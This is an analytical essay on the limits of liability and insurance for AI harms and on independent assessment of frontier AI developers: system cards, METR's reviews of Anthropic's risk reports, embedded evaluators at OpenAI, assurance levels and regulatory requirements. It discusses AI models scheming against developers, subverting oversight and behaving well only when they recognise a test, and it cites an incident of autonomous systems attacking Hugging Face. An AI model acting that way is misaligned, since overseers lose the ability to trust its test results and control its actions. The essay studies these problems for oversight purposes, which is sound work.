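All of these mechanisms weaken when the harm is larger than the seller can pay. Suppose a developer has $500 million in assets and its model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $10 billion in damage. The expected harm is $10 million a year, but the developer can lose only $500 million, so its own expected loss is $500,000 a year. If money were its only motive, it would not spend $1 million a year on a safeguard that removed the danger completely. The richest developers could pay for the whole $10 billion, though probably not for a pandemic. Insurance fills little of the gap, because a policy worth tens of millions of dollars would cover less than a tenth of the damage at SB 53's $1 billion threshold for a catastrophic incident. The law's maximum penalty for a false statement about catastrophic risk is $1 million.

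Rare disasters are also hard to price. If an insurer covers 100 agents for three years and none causes a major loss, the true rate could still be as high as 1% a year, or it could be one in 10,000. The higher rate would require a premium a hundred times as large. Waiting for more data does not help much when vendors replace their models every few months. Many insured products also run on the same few models, so a single fault could produce hundreds of claims at once, which is what insurers try hardest to avoid. They may exclude these losses instead of investigating them.

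Finally, someone has to connect the harm to a product before the seller pays. A fraud victim will rarely know whether an AI system wrote the messages, let alone which one. In Bauer's model, the expected cost of a pledge is proportional to the probability that a client can prove a failure. If victims can trace one harm in a hundred, the seller pays for about 1% of the damage, regardless of the terms of the contract or insurance policy.

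## Independent assessment of frontier AI developers

When a harm could be too large for any seller or insurer to pay for, the public needs reliable evidence of the danger beforehand. For the most capable AI models, most of that evidence comes from the developers. In 2026 some developers began letting outside evaluators work in their offices, on terms that vary considerably.

### System cards and risk reports

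When a developer releases a model, it often publishes a system card describing the model's abilities, safety tests and safeguards. The card is a self-declaration, since the developer chooses the tests, runs most of them and writes up the results. But it contains far more information than a badge, so readers can see what the developer tested, compare the results with those of earlier models and sometimes notice what is missing.

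Developers also invite outsiders to test their models. OpenAI has supported independent evaluations of unreleased models since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged outside tests of deception, hacking ability and long autonomous tasks. It describes these tests as a supplement to its own. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a similar assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol from July 2026, in which the AI safety organisation looked for sabotage and "scheming", which means secretly working against the developer's intentions.

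A risk report goes further than a system card and argues that the danger from a company's models is acceptable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on misalignment, meaning that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. In eight numbered claims, Anthropic argues, for example, that its models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from some kinds of misalignment. It also lists ways it could be wrong. The report includes a review of the argument by Claude, but this review is not independent because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

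Developers' own risk reports can be candid. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes a gap in Anthropic's safeguards that lasted 11 months. The company disclosed the gap in its August report and downgraded a verdict it had given in February. California's SB 53 discourages false statements about catastrophic risk, but outsiders reading a risk report still can't tell what the company overlooked or left out.

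### METR's review of Anthropic's report

In October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. Anthropic had also based its claim on its safeguards and alignment training, in which the reviewers had much less faith.

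They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They had read an internal version, and examples in it that were missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A hypothetical example shows why the reasons behind a risk rating matter. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model that is capable of causing one, is misaligned and gets past the safeguards. A company puts these chances at 2%, 5% and 20%, which multiply to 0.02%. A reviewer accepts the 2% but puts the other two at 50% each, and gets 0.5%. Both might describe the risk as low. But if the next model is certainly capable of causing a catastrophe and the other estimates stay the same, the company's total rises to 1% and the reviewer's to 25%.

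A badge reading "Independently reviewed: low risk" would have been accurate in July, but it would have hidden this disagreement. Readers of METR's review learn that the low-risk finding may not apply to a more capable model, and that Anthropic's monitoring needs attention before the company builds one. These details would matter to a government deciding whether to let a company train a stronger model, though they may not matter to a bank choosing a chatbot.

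The review was lightweight, based only on the written report and without the wider access that Anthropic announced that month. Anthropic could have blocked publication or redacted any part of the review. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. But the right to block a review matters even when a company doesn't use it, because readers see only the reviews that the company allowed.

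METR's other reviews of Anthropic have been similar. In May, METR (2026) assessed an earlier report's argument that Anthropic's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the report's evidence. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used the model, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too crude for the survey to provide much evidence about the risk. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

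Anthropic planned to revise that report after the criticism. METR published its reviews of both the original and the expected revision, and advised readers to use the review of the original. Without it, readers might have seen only the corrected report and not known how much the reviewers had to correct.

In November, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time for the models Anthropic had in mid-July (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). But METR thought it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A badge showing only a pass would have looked the same after the May, October and November reviews.

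### Evaluators inside the company

Until recently, outside evaluators often received a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late to address some dangers, because a company's staff may use a model for months before the public does. A few months before the paper appeared, OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked the AI model host Hugging Face. According to Apollo, the problem arose much earlier in development, so tests of a finished model could not have caught it. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of a model in use.

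METR had already run a pilot in February and March with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes how the companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to go further and give outside evaluators access like an employee's.

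| Arrangement | Access and subject | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access; risk assessments | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months; whether models subvert oversight, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI can request redactions, and must confirm what employees say if Apollo has no other evidence |
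| METR at OpenAI | Records and model versions from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of models' internal workings during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings public |

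Anthropic came closer to its promise with the METR arrangement, which it announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company supplied equipment and workspace. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, emphasises that Anthropic cannot block what METR publishes. This is a clear improvement on the terms of the misalignment review. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

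OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the nonprofit research lab Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can examine a handful of models, their chains of thought, selected internal tests and many records from earlier training runs. It can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves the staff Transluce sends. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined and how those refusals affected its conclusions.

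The limits on talking to employees may matter even more. If an engineer tells an Apollo evaluator that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an engineer with bad news about a manager might well keep quiet.

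In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of an AI safety research group, complained that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the list. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners and OpenAI's decision to invite them voluntarily, but concluded that the programme fell short of what OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

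Payment arrangements also vary. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and office space. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so its commercial interest in the industry extends beyond this contract. Goodfire's work mainly serves OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz compares it to ordinary contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. If OpenAI is still interested, the possibility of a sale gives Goodfire an unusual reason not to offend it.

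By early December the OpenAI pilots appeared to have published no results, unsurprisingly, since Transluce was only due to start that month. At Anthropic, METR published its November review alongside a second study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR disclosed the redactions and listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

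### Four levels of assurance

Readers could compare such arrangements more easily if each report stated how much the evaluators had accepted without checking. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose.

| Level | What the auditors take on trust | Feasible in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Much of what the company tells them; they mainly assess a particular system | Yes; the best existing practice in January 2026 |
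| AAL-2 | Less, because they see more internal information and examine the company as a whole | Yes, as a near-term goal for leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Little, though they cannot rule out every significant deception | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | Nothing that would let the company deceive them significantly | Not yet |

METR's work inside Anthropic appears closest to AAL-2. The October review would rank lower because it relied on a document the company wrote. This is a reason to be less confident in the review's conclusions, though it doesn't make them wrong.

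An auditor can also run every test correctly and still reach a misleading conclusion if the company submits its best-behaved system while customers or its own engineers use another with weaker safeguards. The findings would not apply to the system that most needed checking.

A company may also change a system after the audit. Brundage and colleagues recommend that each finding list the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. For example, a finding that assumes a chatbot cannot send emails should lapse when the developer adds that ability. They suggest continuous automated monitoring for things that change quickly and periodic audits for things that change slowly, such as how a company makes safety decisions. A new model or a serious incident should lead to an extra review.

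They call it an "abstraction error" to treat one part as if it represented the whole. Suppose a model refuses to help with cyberattacks in 99.9% of tests, but the company stores it on a poorly protected server. A thief could copy the model and remove its safeguards through further training. The refusal test would have been accurate, but it would not have detected this danger. An auditor can also make the opposite mistake, since a separate filter can make a weak model safer than it looks in isolation.

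Six people from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, all of which now assess OpenAI, helped write the paper. Other contributors work for AIUC and the product certifier UL Solutions. These organisations would benefit if governments or customers demanded more audits, but they also know more than most people about what audits can detect. The paper acknowledges that the two highest levels are out of reach.

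### What the EU and the White House ask for

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to the most capable models. A developer that signs this chapter must normally have qualified, independent evaluators test a model for serious risks, such as help with biological weapons, as well as running its own tests.

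The code allows two exceptions. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the process. The developer can also skip the evaluation if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for example with a public call lasting 20 working days, and could not appoint any. In that case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

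The second exception is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but it weakens the requirement where it is most needed, because good evaluators may not apply to a developer that offers poor access or an impossible deadline. The results go to the European Commission's AI Office, while the public receives a summary at most, so buyers may not learn whether the developer used an exception. Unlike in a purely private arrangement, though, an authority with legal powers receives the details.

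In the United States, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) reports the deadlines they later agreed to. By the end of December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By 31 January, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

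Companies can meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor, because there is no deadline for the auditor to finish any work. The list of deadlines also does not set a minimum level of access or require the auditor to publish its findings. The timing is also awkward, because companies do not need to have their internal standards in place until a month after they hire the auditors. A company that writes both the standards and the auditor's contract can make both undemanding. OpenAI presents its November pilots as fulfilling its commitments under the accord, so an assessment as narrow as Transluce's could count towards those commitments.

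### Proving that a test took place

Technology could reduce the trust that audits now require. A developer does not want to give outsiders a copy of its model, and an evaluator may not want to share its test questions with the developer, who could train the model to answer them. Readers of the published score therefore have to trust that somebody ran the stated test on the stated model.

Secure hardware is one solution. The developer publishes a digital fingerprint of the model, a short code that changes if the model changes, and the evaluator does the same for the test. Both then load their files into a part of a processor that the machine's other software cannot read. The processor calculates the fingerprints, runs the test and signs the result with a secret key built into the hardware. Anyone can check the signature against the processor maker's records and compare the fingerprints with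 the published ones, without seeing the model or the test.

The chip is the weak point because researchers with physical access to a machine have broken this kind of protection, and the developer or its cloud provider normally has such access. A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof avoids relying on the chip. The developer commits to the model's fingerprint and then proves mathematically that the model with that fingerprint gave the stated results, without revealing the model. But producing the proof takes much more computing power than running the test, which is a serious obstacle for the largest models.

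Neither method shows that the test was any good. A developer could prove that its model scored 100% on ten easy questions. It could also test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. If each of 20 versions has a 10% chance of passing, there is an 88% chance that at least one will pass, and the proof for that version would be genuine. A public log of every attempt would help, although the developer could run unlogged tests on other machines first.

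The proof also does not establish which model answers customers. A service could sign each answer with the fingerprint of the model that produced it, so customers could check that it was the tested model. Even then, the proof would not cover the developer's training methods, security or incident response plans. These methods are most useful for ruling out a simple deception, swapping one model for another, and evaluators would still have to do most of their other work.

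### Objections to outside assessment

Readers cannot check METR's reasoning about Anthropic because most of the best evidence is redacted. METR acknowledges that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that safety standards cannot develop if people must rely on opaque judgements.

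Anthropic replies that some of the information could help malicious actors or competitors, and that a trusted evaluator is better than no outside access. That is true, but a company has an interest in defining "sensitive" broadly. Under Transluce's agreement, the complete report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which partly addresses this problem, though a regulator would be a more independent recipient.

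Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic could take away any power METR has over it, and that METR has personal ties to the people it assesses. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI companies' employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but METR lacks the legal powers that bank supervisors have.

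METR's criticism of Anthropic's reports suggests that these ties have not made it lenient, though nobody knows whether a more distant reviewer would have been harsher. METR's lack of authority is a harder objection to answer, because METR can warn the public but cannot stop a company from training or using a model. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR's only remaining leverage would be the bad publicity.

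Evaluators with the necessary expertise are scarce. METR is assessing Anthropic and OpenAI, and two more developers took part in its pilot earlier in the year. The accord will increase demand for evaluators while companies are competing for the same specialists. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announces that Anthropic and Accenture expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. The money should help, but it takes time to train people to understand how these models fail. Until there are more evaluators, it makes sense to concentrate assessments on the few developers whose models could do the most damage.

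Cotra thinks words such as "verify" and "audit" overstate what AI evaluations can show. There is no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control, and a good score may only mean that the model learned during training to do well on that kind of test. A financial auditor can check a company's accounts against its bank statements, but an AI evaluator often has no comparable record.

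Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) answers part of this objection by proposing that evaluators try to confirm or disprove specific claims by the developer. At OpenAI, Apollo will examine, among other claims, whether models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A single clear example would disprove that claim, but failing to find one would be much less conclusive, and the public report should make this difference clear.

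A model may behave better when it can tell it is being evaluated. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of ordinary tasks, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. If it treated tests like ordinary tasks, an evaluator who ran 100 of them would have an 87% chance of seeing at least one problem. Because it recognises most of them, the chance is only 18%. Running 1,000 similar tests would raise it to about 86%, but would not help with a model that recognised every test.

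With better access, evaluators can also read a model's chain of thought for signs that it suspects a test, as Transluce will be able to do, or analyse its internal workings, which is Goodfire's speciality. Apollo will check whether the reasoning behind an attempt at subversion would be detectable. Records of ordinary work inside the company may be the most useful evidence, because the model had less reason to think that anyone was testing it. But these records cover only the tasks that employees gave it, and a model may behave differently when it gets new tools or a chance to do more damage.
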